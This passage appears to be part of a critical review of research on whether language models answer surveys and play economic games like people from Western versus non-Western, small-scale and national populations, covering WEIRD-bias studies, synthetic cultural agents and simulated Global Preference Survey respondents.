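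Researchers can also test a model's fairness by instructing it to behave badly. When Yadav and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.8 to be greedy, it still proposed an equal split to fair or greedy responders. But it kept 89% to 90% of the total when the responder was selfless, which a fixed habit of splitting equally can't explain. The equal splits could come from politeness that persists despite the instruction, or they could be good strategy against a responder who would refuse anything less.

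### Who writes and who rates

A little under half of the pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers take text from, are in English. English can make up a much larger share of a finished training set. Multilingual text was only about 8% of the training tokens for Meta's Llama 3 models, according to the company's 2024 report.

Many people write nothing online because they have no internet access. *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) cites a United Nations estimate of about 3.6 billion such people in 2023, which appears to be too high. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that counts internet users, put the number at 2.6 billion for that year and 2.2 billion for 2025. That is still about a quarter of humanity, concentrated in the poorest countries. Foragers and subsistence farmers like those in the field experiments appear in the training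 text mostly through what anthropologists, missionaries and journalists write about them.

People can be online without being represented in the training text. Qi, Papyshev and colleagues, in *Whose Values Prevail?* (2025), note that even when a developer publishes its training data, there is often no information about who wrote it. As substitutes, they used a country's number of internet users, the share of its people online, and a rating of internet freedom that covers access, censorship and users' rights. Only internet freedom helped explain why one OpenAI model's answers were closer to some countries than to others, and only in part.

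Even less is known about the people who rate answers. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, suggests that they are not mostly Western. Only 19 contractors answered its survey, and the largest groups were Filipinos and Bangladeshis, at 22% each, followed by Americans at 17%. The contractors were also following OpenAI's instructions, and the company had selected them partly for how well their judgments agreed with those of its own researchers, so raters outside the West can still pass on an American company's standards.

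### "Which Humans?"

Atari and his colleagues, including Joseph Henrich, objected to researchers calling language models "human-like" without saying which humans they meant. They used answers from 94,278 people in 65 nations, collected between 2017 and 2022 for the seventh round of the World Values Survey. They put the same questions to OpenAI's GPT and collected 1,000 answers to each, about as many as in one country's sample. After they cleaned the data, 262 variables remained.

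When the researchers grouped nations by similarity, GPT was closest to the United States and Uruguay, followed by a cluster that included Canada, Great Britain, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands. It was furthest from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

For the main test, the team correlated GPT's answers with each nation's average answers across all the questions. They compared these correlations with each nation's cultural distance from the United States, using a survey-based measure by Muthukrishna and colleagues that was available for 49 of the nations. GPT resembled a nation less the greater that distance was (*r* = −0.70). Distance accounts for about half of the variation in similarity (*r*² = 0.49).

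This correlation results partly from how it was measured. The cultural distances also come from the World Values Survey, so any model that answered the survey like an American would show a similar correlation. The correlations with wealth and with the UN's Human Development Index were even stronger, both 0.85, so the pattern may have as much to do with economic development as with distance from American culture.

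Two further tasks went beyond attitudes. In one, GPT picked the two most closely related words from a set of three, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard". WEIRD people tend to pair words by category (hair and beard) rather than by use (hair and shampoo). Over 1,100 runs with 20 sets of words, GPT's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. In the other task, GPT listed ways an average person might complete the sentence "I am…". It mostly gave personal traits, as WEIRD people do, rather than family and social roles.

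The paper also found that GPT was an outlier among all the populations, though researchers who cite the paper often leave this out. The team reduced the survey answers to 20 underlying dimensions, and on two of them it stood apart from every nation. GPT was closest to WEIRD countries, but a model can be closer to Americans than to Ethiopians and still be quite far from both.

The team thought the training text was the most likely source of the bias, and summed this up as "WEIRD in, WEIRD out". They also mentioned post-training as a possible influence, but did not test the two explanations against each other.

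### Newer models and models from other countries

Qi and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 Instruct's answers to 47 questions about social values with those of people in 64 countries and territories. They scored each place on each of the five WEIRD traits. With the other traits held constant, only being Western and being rich predicted a closer match, and wealth mattered more. The model also represented East Asia and Russia relatively well. Comparing only Americans and Japanese would therefore miss the people the model represents worst, who mostly live in poorer countries.

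*Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) found that wealth was less important. For each of five models, the study ranked countries by how closely the model matched their people, then compared that ranking with the countries' rankings on the WEIRD traits. For GPT-3.5, the correlation was 0.42 with democracy, 0.28 with being Western and 0.17 with wealth. The two studies used different questions and different measures of similarity, so the overall tilt towards WEIRD countries seems better supported than any claim about which trait drives it.

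BLOOM, which was trained on text in 46 languages, had the weakest tilt of the five, with correlations of 0.30 for democracy and 0.11 for being Western. Qwen, a Chinese model, was also less WEIRD than the GPT models. Both results support the idea that the training text matters, but BLOOM and GPT-3.5 differ in many other ways, including their post-training.

Studies disagree on whether Chinese models answer like Chinese people. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) found that Qwen came close to Chinese scores on every cultural dimension it tested, while DeepSeek often resembled American models. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) tested how well an American, a Polish and a Chinese model could answer as people from those three countries, and none did best on its own country. The Chinese model,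 Qwen3-4B, matched Chinese people worst of all, though it was less than half the size of the other two, which may have contributed.

In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) repeated the word-pairing task with GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. GPT-4o, the American model, was more likely than ERNIE to pair words for things that are used together, the reverse of the difference between American and Chinese people. A model's country of origin is evidently a poor guide to how it will answer.

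In the broadest recent retest, *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) asked 12 models from the United States, Europe, China and an Arabic-language project ten survey questions, and placed the answers on a cultural map of 88 countries. One axis runs from survival to self-expression values, and the other from traditional to secular values. The ten models that answered enough questions to be placed all landed in the self-expression half, where Western countries tend to be.

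Nguyen and Ahmad doubt that training text alone explains this. Three Qwen models trained on a great deal of Chinese text fell on the same side of the map as the American models. AceGPT, which had further training on Arabic text, refused to answer a question about national pride, so it couldn't be placed. But Nguyen and Ahmad asked everything in English, which may have favoured Western answers, and we can learn little from a refusal about what the Arabic text contributed.

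### WEIRD, or peculiar to models?

*Machine Bias* (2025), by Boelaert and colleagues, reports that language models tested with opinion polls showed a strong bias and little variety on each topic, but that the direction of the bias changed at random from one topic to the next. The team calls this "machine bias". If models had simply absorbed Western values, their errors should lean the same way on every topic. The team argues that critics are right to distrust simulated respondents, but probably for the wrong reasons.

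Some opinions that models appear to hold come from the way the answer options are ordered and labelled. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2024) tested 43 models on a US census survey and found that they favoured certain positions and labels, such as the answer marked "A". When the researchers shuffled the options to remove this effect, the answers approached random choice. A model that answers at random will seem to represent whichever group has the most evenly spread answers, whatever that group believes.

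The wording of the prompt also affects the results. In Nguyen and Ahmad's experiment, a friendly or combative tone moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, as far as some countries are from each other. For 42% of model-question pairs, the variation from wording and random sampling was larger than the typical difference between models. This makes it hard to say that one model is more Western than another. It casts less doubt on the tilt the models share, because models that give similar answers will differ little from each other even if each measurement is precise.

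Hu and colleagues attribute the lack of variety to post-training. When they asked ERNIE in English how often it would ideally like to experience calm and similar pleasant states, it gave the highest rating in all 100 runs. Americans typically value excitement more and Chinese people value calm more, but ERNIE rated both highly. The researchers think a "helpful assistant" persona hides whatever cultural tendencies the model picked up earlier. That is plausible, but they did not test a base version of ERNIE.

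*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) reports that, in Mandarin, DeepSeek judged questionable behaviour more strictly than four Western models did in dilemmas about institutions, but more leniently in dilemmas between individuals. The paper concludes that content moderation explains this combination better than a general Chinese outlook does.

The two accounts are compatible. A model's answers can lean towards those of people in rich Western countries when averaged over hundreds of questions, even if its error on any single question follows no human group. The lean is well replicated, but a researcher can't use it to predict which way the model will be wrong on a new question, such as how to divide $10.

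### From survey answers to offers

Nearly all of this evidence comes from surveys. Some of it should also apply to games, because the model, its training text and its post-training are the same in both. The lack of variety clearly carries over. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found that models' survey answers were far more concentrated than people's, and in games many default agents make nearly the same offer every time. Models are also sensitive to wording in both surveys and games.

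The slope in "Which Humans?" is much less likely to carry over to ultimatum offers. Students in Pittsburgh, Tokyo and Yogyakarta make almost the same offers on average, so a model that matches one group matches all three, however much their survey answers differ. An offer of half is about as close to the mean for the Sursurunga of Papua New Guinea as to the mean for rural Missourians. The Sursurunga are not in the World Values Survey, and a model making the same offer as them is not a reason to expect it to share their values.

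A WEIRD score on an attitude survey doesn't establish that a model plays like WEIRD people, let alone that it plays unlike everyone else. If attitudes determined play, a model with thoroughly American attitudes would give like Americans in the dictator game. But American students most often give nothing, while many models give half every time.

### Features behind generosity in one model

Examining a model's internals can show more directly why it gives what it does. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (April 2026, revised October) studies Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small post-trained model. In the dictator game, the model gave away 46.4% with no persona, 49.1% when the prompt called it "generous" and 22.1% when the prompt called it "selfish".

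The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's internal activity under those two prompts. This tool breaks the activity into a large number of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable idea. They kept 2,048 features that consistently differed between the generous and selfish prompts, about 0.024% of the total. Some made words such as "split" and "equal" more likely, and others words such as "zero" and "minimal".

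To test whether the features affected gifts or were only correlated with them, the researchers ran the generous prompt but replaced some features' activity with values recorded under the selfish prompt. Replacing the values of 328 features that were more active in reasoning tasks than in quick judgments lowered the average gift by 10.3 percentage points. Doing the same for a similar number of features associated with quick judgments lowered it by 1.0 point, and for randomly chosen features from the rest of the set, by 0.6 points. The reverse swap, which put values from the generous prompt into the selfish one, raised gifts.

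The team then combined the differences into a single adjustment to apply to a neutral prompt. It moved dictator gifts towards half when applied in the generous direction and towards nothing in the selfish direction. It also worked in games the team had not used to find the features. In a trust game, where an investor decides how much to hand to a partner who may return some of it, the average investment rose from 16.4% to 43.2% in the generous direction and fell to 2.8% in the selfish one. Answers to three number puzzles hardly changed, so the adjustment did not simply make the model produce larger numbers.

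In the ultimatum game, the generous adjustment raised offers, but it also raised the lowest offer the model would accept as a responder. A more generous responder would presumably accept less, so the features seem to have more to do with equal shares than with kindness.

These results count against the idea that the model retrieves a separate memorised answer for each game. They don't rule out recall, since all of the games are textbook examples. A simpler explanation may be that adjusting the features has much the same effect as adding the word "generous" or "selfish" to the prompt, since the researchers found the features by contrasting those two words. The study examined only the post-trained model, so it can't show whether the features came from everyday text or from post-training. Repeating it on the base version of Llama would help to settle that.

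## Agents told to play as members of small-scale societies

Field experiments in remote communities are slow and expensive, and they intrude on the people who take part. González Bonorino and colleagues tried to preview such experiments by giving a language model a description of a society and telling it to play as a member. They built six of these players, which they call "synthetic cultural agents", for the Hadza, the Machiguenga, the Tsimane, the Aché, the Orma and the Yanomami, who live in the rainforest of Venezuela and Brazil. Field researchers had already run the ultimatum game with the first five. As far as the team knew, nobody had run either game with the Yanomami.

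The study appeared in January 2025. A revised version from late 2025, González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja's *LLMs Can Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, was on the programme of the American Economic Association's 2026 meeting. It reports the same data but makes more cautious claims about what they prove. Both versions conclude that the agents play qualitatively like real people wherever human data exist, but the appendix tables give little support for this.

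### From a web search to a player

To build an agent, the team's program first searched Google for the society's characteristics and copied the text of the top results. It split this text into 2,000-word chunks, represented the meaning of each chunk as a list of numbers, and used these numbers to pick the chunks most relevant to a request for a cultural profile. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, gives a model documents to work from so that it relies less on what it learned in training.

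A second model wrote the profile from the selected chunks, using a prompt that listed topics to cover, including lifestyle, economic system, political ideologies, values and kinship. In the published code, this model is GPT-4, limited to 500 tokens, or a little under 400 words. González Bonorino and colleagues also tried GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, and found Claude's profiles more coherent and detailed than GPT-4o's. They had also tested two simpler methods. Profiles written from a model's memory contained errors and sometimes broke off early, and a ready-made search agent did not show where its information came from.

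The team put the finished profile in the system prompt for GPT-3.5, along with an instruction to answer as a representative member of the tribe. They chose this model because it was cheap and fast. For each of three roles (dictator, proposer and responder), they asked 11 yes-or-no questions 100 times each at a temperature of 1, which produced 1,100 answers per society.

The model also had to explain each answer. The team used the explanations to check that the model had understood the game and that the profile was influencing its choices. However, the prompt told the model to answer yes or no before giving its explanation.

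### Refusals of low offers

The responders provide the best evidence that the agents resemble people. In the field, the Hadza often refused low offers, while the Tsimane and the Machiguenga hardly ever did. The synthetic Hadza also refused low offers more often than the other two agents. The table compares the agents with the people in the 2005 field study by Henrich and colleagues. The team that tested the agents reported average refusals for offers of 10% to 30%. Because the human counts cover only offers of up to 20%, the table also gives the agents' refusals for offers of 10% and 20%.

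| Society | Agent, offers of 10–30% | Agent, offers of 10–20% | People, offers up to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadza | 77% | 87% | 9 of 21 |
| Aché | 73% | 79% | 0 of 2 |
| Orma | 72% | 77% | No such offers |
| Tsimane | 68% | 75% | 0 of 5 |
| Machiguenga | 54% | 54% | 1 of 10 |
| Yanomami | 91% | 95% | No data |

Among the societies with human data, the Hadza agent did refuse most often. The paper reports that it refused significantly more often than both the Tsimane and the Machiguenga agents, but the paper's pairwise tests confirm only the difference from the Machiguenga agent. For the Hadza and the Tsimane, the p-value is 0.31 after correction for multiple comparisons, so the nine-point gap could easily be chance.

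The agents also refused far more often than people did. Some of the human counts are too small to prove much; the Aché, for example, received only two low offers. The Tsimane evidence is stronger than it looks in the table, because responders accepted all of the roughly 33 offers at or below 30% (47% of 70). If real Tsimane refused such offers 68% of the time, as the agent did, that many acceptances without a refusal would be practically impossible. If the Machiguenga refused 54% of low offers, the chance of one refusal or none among ten responders would be below 1%.

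González Bonorino and colleagues acknowledge that their agents refused offers too often. They suggest that this may be a flaw in the method, or that the profiles describe these societies as they are now, with larger communities and closer ties to markets than during the fieldwork. The second explanation has some support, since people from larger communities in the 2010 field project were more willing to refuse low offers.

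But contact with markets can't explain why the agents also turned down generous offers. Their refusal rate for an equal split ranged from 17% (Hadza) to 63% (Yanomami). Even when the proposer offered the whole $10, they refused 17% to 62% of the time. Market contact might make people less willing to accept a small share, but there is no obvious reason why it would make them refuse half, which Western students almost always accept.

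In one published answer, the Hadza agent refused $6, saying that receiving more than the proposer would go against Hadza ideas of equality. The real Hadza mainly refused small offers. Refusing more than half would be less surprising from an Au or Gnau responder.

### Offers of 60%, whoever is playing

As proposers, the agents most often agreed to give 60%, although the Tsimane agent agreed equally often to give 70% and the Yanomami agent 50%. In the five societies with human data, real people's most common offer was at most 50%, and among the Machiguenga it was 15%.

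The next table shows how often each agent agreed to give 60%, and the average of the divisions it agreed to, weighted by how many times it agreed to each. This average is only roughly equivalent to a mean offer.

| Society | Yeses to 60%, out of 100 | Average division agreed to | Mean offer by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga | 75 | 57% | 26% |
| Hadza | 65 | 55% | 33% |
| Orma | 63 | 58% | 44% |
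| Aché | 51 | 55% | 48% |
| Tsimane | 38 | 56% | 37% |

The human means differ by 22 percentage points, but the agents' averages differ by only about four. The Machiguenga made the lowest offers of these five peoples, yet the agent told to play as a Machiguenga was the most willing to give 60%.

The agents differed much more in how often they said yes. Across the 11 divisions, the Machiguenga agent agreed 330 times out of 1,100, the Tsimane agent 181 times and the Yanomami agent 73 times. In its main statistical test, the team checked whether the rate of agreement depended on the society, after allowing for the size of the offer. The result can be highly significant simply because some agents say yes more often overall, even if every agent prefers the same division.

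González Bonorino and colleagues judged the agents by whether they reproduced three findings from fieldwork: people are not purely selfish, societies differ, and economic and social conditions affect how people play. The first two are so easy to reproduce that a program could do it without any information about the societies, by tossing a coin weighted differently for each one. The third is harder because the agents have to differ in the right direction, and as proposers they did not.

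### Dictators who said no to everything

The prompt told the synthetic dictators that an experimenter proposed they give "at most" a certain amount and keep the rest, and asked whether they accepted this split. The wording is confusing, since someone who gives at most $5 might give nothing. The prompt also didn't say what would happen to the money if a dictator refused.

The agents answered yes only 178 times out of 6,600, or just under 3%. They accepted an equal split 13 times out of 600. These answers don't give a distribution of gifts. If the Orma agent accepted a gift of 40% five times in 100, that doesn't mean 5% of Orma would give 40%, because the agent didn't indicate what it would do the rest of the time.

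González Bonorino and colleagues focused mainly on the proposal to give nothing, which received the most yes answers: 21 from the Tsimane agent, 20 from the Machiguenga, 11 from the Orma, 7 from the Hadza, 3 from the Aché and 1 from the Yanomami. They see this pattern as a sign that the agents reflect real differences between the societies, because Tsimane and Machiguenga gardeners cooperate mostly within the family while the Aché share widely.

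The researchers knew of no published dictator games with the Machiguenga or the Aché, so that comparison is untested. Results are available for the Tsimane and the Hadza, and the agents got the order of their generosity wrong. According to the paper's summary of earlier research, the most common gift was half among the Tsimane and between nothing and 10% among the Hadza. Yet the Tsimane agent agreed to give nothing three times as often as the Hadza agent, a statistically significant difference.

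The Yanomami agent answered yes to only four of 1,100 questions. A selfish dictator would agree to give nothing, but this agent did so only once in 100 tries, which doesn't fit the team's description of its play as closer to pure self-interest than that of the other agents. In the revised version, the team speculates that exchange creates lasting obligations among the Yanomami, who might therefore reject every division to avoid new ones. That may be true of the Yanomami, but something in their profile may also have made GPT-3.5 more likely to answer no.

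### ChatGPT without a profile

The team also ran the games with a default agent, GPT-3.5 without any cultural profile, as its benchmark for WEIRD populations. As a dictator, the default agent never agreed to give nothing. As a proposer, it most often agreed to give 60%. As a responder, it refused almost every offer of half or less.

Western students play differently, most often giving nothing as dictators and rarely refusing an offer of half. González Bonorino and colleagues point out the difference in dictator giving and note that other researchers have also found ChatGPT more generous than people. The refusals of half are more unusual. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, a 2025 review of work on models as experimental subjects, describes earlier results in which both models and people almost always accepted offers of half or more. The refusals may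 therefore come from the wording or the yes-or-no format in this study. In any case, an agent that played more like this benchmark would not be playing more like Western people.

The cultural profiles lowered the refusal rate for low offers from nearly 100% to between 54% and 91%, which is closer to the human figures. But this may only mean that the agents' answers became more random, since added randomness lowers any refusal rate that starts near 100%. The answers to larger offers are consistent with this. Most of the agents accepted offers of 50% to 100% between half and four-fifths of the time, with no steady rise as the offers grew.

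### One imagined person per society

In the revised version of their paper, González Bonorino and colleagues state that each agent stands for a representative member of a population and that they do not model variation within it. The 100 answers to a question therefore all come from the same imagined Hadza person.

Fieldworkers found differences between Hadza camps and between Tsimane villages. An agent told to play a representative member of either society can't show these differences, because its profile doesn't specify a camp or village.

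Treating the agent as one person also changes how to interpret the significance tests, because with enough repetitions even a trivial difference between two prompts becomes statistically significant. The tests show that GPT-3.5 answered differently when given different profiles, but the cause could be the culture described, the length of the profile or a few prominent words. To separate these causes, the team could have written several profiles of each society and checked whether they led to similar play. The published tables give only one set of answers per society.

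### Profiles written by outsiders

González Bonorino and colleagues say that WEIRD people wrote most of the text behind their profiles, and name Wikipedia and *National Geographic* as common sources. Their examples of sources for the Hadza also include a radio network's story about gut bacteria, a blog post calling the Hadza way of life "depression-proof", and a page from the Nature Conservancy, an American conservation charity.

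Sources like these tend to describe a people's values in general and flattering terms, and the agents' explanations do the same. The team also demonstrated a third experiment, on the endowment effect, the tendency to value something more once you own it. In one chat, the Aché agent said it would prefer palm pith to guava, received the guava, and then declined to swap. It repeatedly mentioned its belief in sharing and generosity. A single conversation isn't evidence of how the Aché trade, but it shows how heavily the agent relied on one idea about them.

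Other researchers have found similar stereotyping with larger groups. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison of models with 3,200 people from 16 social groups. When a model answered as a member of a group, its answers tended to be closer to what outsiders expected of the group than to what its members said. *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) reports that models also stereotype the moral values of non-Western nations.

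González Bonorino and colleagues suggest building future profiles from songs and stories that ethnographers have collected, or from new interviews and observations that do not involve the games. This would bring the profiles closer to people's own accounts, but the agents might still not play as those people do, because what people say about sharing can differ from how they divide money from a visiting researcher.

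### Answers that were already in print

Henrich published the Machiguenga results in 2000, and the other field results followed within a few years. GPT-3.5's training text very probably included descriptions of these results, and the web search could also have returned them. The revised paper therefore acknowledges that it does not meet a standard proposed by the economists Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Ashesh Rambachan, which requires that the data used to check a model not appear in its training text.

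The team replies that repeating known results is still useful if it makes an agent more representative of a people. But researchers can already read the results for the Hadza or the Machiguenga. They would need an agent mainly for people like the Yanomami, for whom there are no known results.

Memorized results do not seem to have helped GPT-3.5 much, since its agents missed most of the published figures. Memorization would be a more serious problem with a newer model that matched more of them. If an agent playing as a Machiguenga offered 26%, the model might have inferred the offer from how the Machiguenga live, or it might have repeated the figure from Henrich's paper.

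Even a model that had never seen the results could mislead researchers who compare societies. Hullman and colleagues explain that a model's errors must also be unrelated to what researchers are comparing. If every agent refused low offers 40 percentage points too often, researchers could subtract 40 points and compare the societies fairly. In this study, the Hadza and Machiguenga agents refused offers of 10% and 20% about 44 points more often than people refused offers of up to 20%, and the Tsimane agent about 75 points more often. No single correction would fix all three, although these gaps are imprecise because the human samples are small.

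The human benchmark contains mistakes too. The appendix gives the Orma's mean offer in the ultimatum game as 31%, but in the 2005 field study Henrich and colleagues report 31% as their mean gift in the dictator game and 44% as their mean ultimatum offer. The revised version keeps the wrong figure in its appendix and says in the main text that the Orma made low offers. It also gives the most common offer as 50% for the Aché and 25% for the Tsimane, where the field study has 40% and 50%. Correcting the Orma figure would bring the Orma's offers slightly closer to their agent's, so the mistake did not make the method look better, but it shows that the team compared the agents with the field data loosely.

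### Pilot studies and a test in the field

González Bonorino and colleagues propose using the agents to try out procedures and form hypotheses before expensive fieldwork, without disturbing the people concerned. They do not want the agents to replace human participants. Hullman and colleagues also see a place for simulations that researchers use to choose a study design and then check against results from people.

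This use is much more modest, and a bad prediction does less harm if researchers treat it only as something to test. An agent can also reveal some problems with a procedure. For instance, the dictators refused almost every time, which was a good reason to rewrite the prompt before continuing.

An agent is less likely to show where villagers would struggle with the instructions, as several Machiguenga did. GPT-3.5 was probably trained on many descriptions of the ultimatum game, so its success in following the rules is weak evidence that someone new to the game would understand them.

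Hypotheses drawn from simulated differences between societies could also lead fieldworkers to look for differences that don't exist, because models often produce effects that people do not. Hullman and colleagues cite a project that repeated 156 published experiments with language models. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people.

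Bin Tareaf is somewhat more favourable about default agents. In a game where players contribute to a common pot, eight of 11 models gave about as much as people in the first round, but the models did not reproduce the fall in people's contributions in later rounds. Bin Tareaf therefore considers it reasonable to use agents for hypotheses about how an interaction begins. However, that result compares default agents with standard human benchmarks. The synthetic cultural agents were wrong about even the first move in the ultimatum and dictator games, which have only one round.

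González Bonorino and colleagues say the ideal test would be to choose a society where nobody has run the games, build the agent and record its play, and only then do the fieldwork. Such tests are rare. In a review cited by Hullman and colleagues, only one of 53 studies comparing models with people tested the models on new scenarios.

The Yanomami agent's answers already provide predictions for such a test. Taken literally, they imply that Yanomami responders would refuse about nine in ten offers between 10% and 30%, and more than six in ten equal splits. Testing the second prediction would be especially informative because most people play so differently. The agent's dictator answers cannot be used this way because they do not indicate what a Yanomami dictator would give.

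It is unclear whether a better model would play more accurately. The team tried GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus in place of GPT-3.5 and saw no significant gains in reasoning or coherence, but the published tables cover only GPT-3.5. All three models are now several generations old, and nobody seems to have published a replication with newer models for any of the six societies.

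## Agents given a nationality or another language

González Bonorino and colleagues judged their synthetic Machiguenga against fieldwork that covered only 21 pairs of players. Far more data exist on whole countries, because economists have surveyed tens of thousands of people around the world about giving, trust and revenge. Models have also been trained on much more text about Ghana or Peru than about any one group of foragers or gardeners. So if assigning a model an identity works at all, it should work for nationalities.

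### The Global Preference Survey

The largest source of data is the Global Preference Survey, which Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, describe. In 2012, the polling company Gallup interviewed about 80,000 people in 76 countries, which together hold about 90% of the world's population. Most countries had a representative sample of around 1,000 people. Twelve questions measured patience, willingness to take risks and four social traits:

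- Altruism: how much of an unexpected €1,000 people would donate to a good cause, and how willing they are to give without expecting anything in return.
- Positive reciprocity: how expensive a present they would give a stranger who helped them when they were lost, and how willing they are to return a favour.
- Negative reciprocity: how willing they are to take revenge, and to punish unfair treatment of themselves or of others, even at a cost.
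- Trust: how far they assume that people have only the best intentions.

Altruism is the trait closest to giving in the dictator game, and negative reciprocity is closest to refusing a low offer in the ultimatum game. Nobody received or gave away money in the survey, but the team had picked the questions that best predicted what people did in experiments with real payment. Those experiments took place in Germany, so the survey relies on the same questions predicting what people do elsewhere. There is some evidence for this, since in almost all of the countries people with higher scores for the social traits were more likely to donate, volunteer and help strangers.

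The table gives average scores by region, in standard deviations from the world average.

| Region | Altruism | Negative reciprocity | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Canada and Australia | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| South and East Asia | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| North Africa and the Middle East | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Western Europe | −0.04 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| South America | −0.05 | −0.16 | −0.10 |
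| Sub-Saharan Africa | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.33 |
| Eastern Europe | −0.22 | 0.10 | −0.07 |

On altruism, Western Europe is closer to South America than to the United States, so a model that answered like an American would be wrong about much of the West too. Differences between countries account for only 12.3% of the variation in altruism and 7% of the variation in negative reciprocity, so a realistic set of agents would differ slightly by nationality and much more within each nationality.

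### Seventy thousand simulated respondents

*Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences* reports an attempt to replicate the survey by simulating each respondent. The researchers gave a model each real person's age, gender, region, country and self-rated ability at maths, then asked it the survey questions one at a time. They wrote the prompts in the local language and scaled sums of money to the country, as the original survey had. They used seven models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. They ran GPT-4o mini again entirely in English, which made eight sets of answers, each from about 70,000 simulated people.

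The simulation covers 74 countries. The researchers left out Morocco because Google's translation service did not support Moroccan Arabic and earlier work had found GPT models unreliable in it. They left out Cambodia because GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers there were often off the scale or unreadable. In the remaining countries, they simulated only people whom Gallup had interviewed in each country's most common survey language. This kept about 90% of the original sample, but only half of it in India and 29% in Rwanda. The omissions probably make the models look slightly better than they are, since the researchers dropped at least two countries where they expected or saw poor performance.

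### Better on individuals than on countries

Within each country, the researchers checked whether people who scored higher on a trait also had higher-scoring simulated counterparts. Counting each model in each country as one case, this was true in 93% of cases for altruism, 85% for negative reciprocity and 51% for trust. Chance alone would give about 50%.

The link was weak even where it was reliable. Averaged over all six traits, when a simulated person scored one point higher, the real person scored only about 0.09 points higher. That figure fell to 0.02 once the researchers allowed for gender, age and maths ability, so the predictions added little to those three facts. Allowing for country instead left it at 0.09, though it should have fallen noticeably if the models had been good at telling countries apart.

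The researchers then tested whether the simulated data would have led economists to the same conclusions as the real data. They took 18 published findings about individuals, such as that women are more altruistic than men, and 35 about countries, such as that richer countries are more patient. A model counted as reproducing a country finding if the correlation in its simulated data had the right sign and was significant at the 10% level.

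| Model | Findings about individuals (of 18) | Findings about countries (of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 12 | 8 |
| GPT-4o mini, in English | 12 | 7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 14 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini, in local languages | 14 | 1 |

The models reproduced about two-thirds of the findings about individuals and about a fifth of those about countries. Chance would produce roughly two of the 35 country findings, so GPT-4o clearly did better than chance. However, economists had published these results by 2022, so GPT-4o may have learned some of them from its training text.

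Some of the errors were large. Among real people, a country's average patience correlates at 0.63 with its income per person. In the simulations, this correlation ranged from −0.29 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.29 for GPT-4o. Real people also tend to be more trusting in countries further from the equator (a correlation of 0.28), but GPT-4o's simulated people tended to be less trusting there (−0.52).

Simulating more people would not fix this, because the models' averages for each country are stable, though often wrong. When the researchers split each country's simulated people into two random halves, the halves' averages had a correlation of 0.99 across countries.

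Using local languages did not clearly help. GPT-4o mini reproduced seven country findings in English and only one in local languages, but a programming error in the local-language run makes the comparison unfair. Whenever the model answered zero to a question about its own willingness or trust, the program treated the answer as missing and asked again until it got another number. The researchers fixed the error before the English run, so it may explain some of the difference.

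### Is accuracy lower outside rich countries?

The simulated people resembled real ones more closely in richer countries and in those with better digital infrastructure. The number of internet users and the size of the population made little or no difference. This is slightly surprising if the resemblance depends on the amount of text from a country, since India has far more people online than Norway.

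The effect of wealth is small. The researchers estimate that a country with ten times the income per person of another would have an average error about 0.12 standard deviations smaller and a correlation between real and simulated people only about 0.02 higher. They did not test cultural distance from the United States, so the study supports a claim about poor countries more directly than one about non-WEIRD countries. A rich but culturally distant country like Saudi Arabia would help separate the effects of wealth and cultural distance.

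Outside games, *Beyond WEIRD* (2025) asked GPT-4 to answer questions about sustainability, financial literacy and women's employment as people from the United States, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. GPT-4's average answers were reasonably similar to those of real participants in all three countries. But across the full set of questions, the correlation between simulated and real answers tended to be weaker for the two Gulf states, even though both are wealthy.

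The study also found that in all three countries, GPT-4's simulated participants were more progressive and more financially literate than the real ones, but this bias was smaller in the Gulf states than in the United States. A model can therefore reproduce the pattern of a population's answers less accurately and still have a smaller average bias, so whether it is less accurate outside the West depends on the measure.

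*Simulating human well being with large language models* found a more straightforward decline in accuracy, using data from 64,000 people in 64 countries. Four models produced plausible patterns, such as higher well-being among richer and healthier people, but their largest errors were in countries underrepresented in digital data. Ordinary statistical models did better than the language models, though they had the advantage of being fitted to other people's answers to the same survey. The comparison is still relevant to anyone who has such data and is choosing a tool.

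### Stereotyping and flattening

Models answering as members of a group repeatedly make two kinds of error. They exaggerate the differences between groups (stereotyping), and they reduce or erase the differences between members of the same group (flattening).

Among real people, women score about 0.10 standard deviations higher than men on altruism. When language models simulated answers to the Global Preference Survey, the average gap was wider in all eight sets of answers, by amounts ranging from 0.06 standard deviations for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.45 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models tended to exaggerate the gap more in countries where gender stereotypes are stronger.

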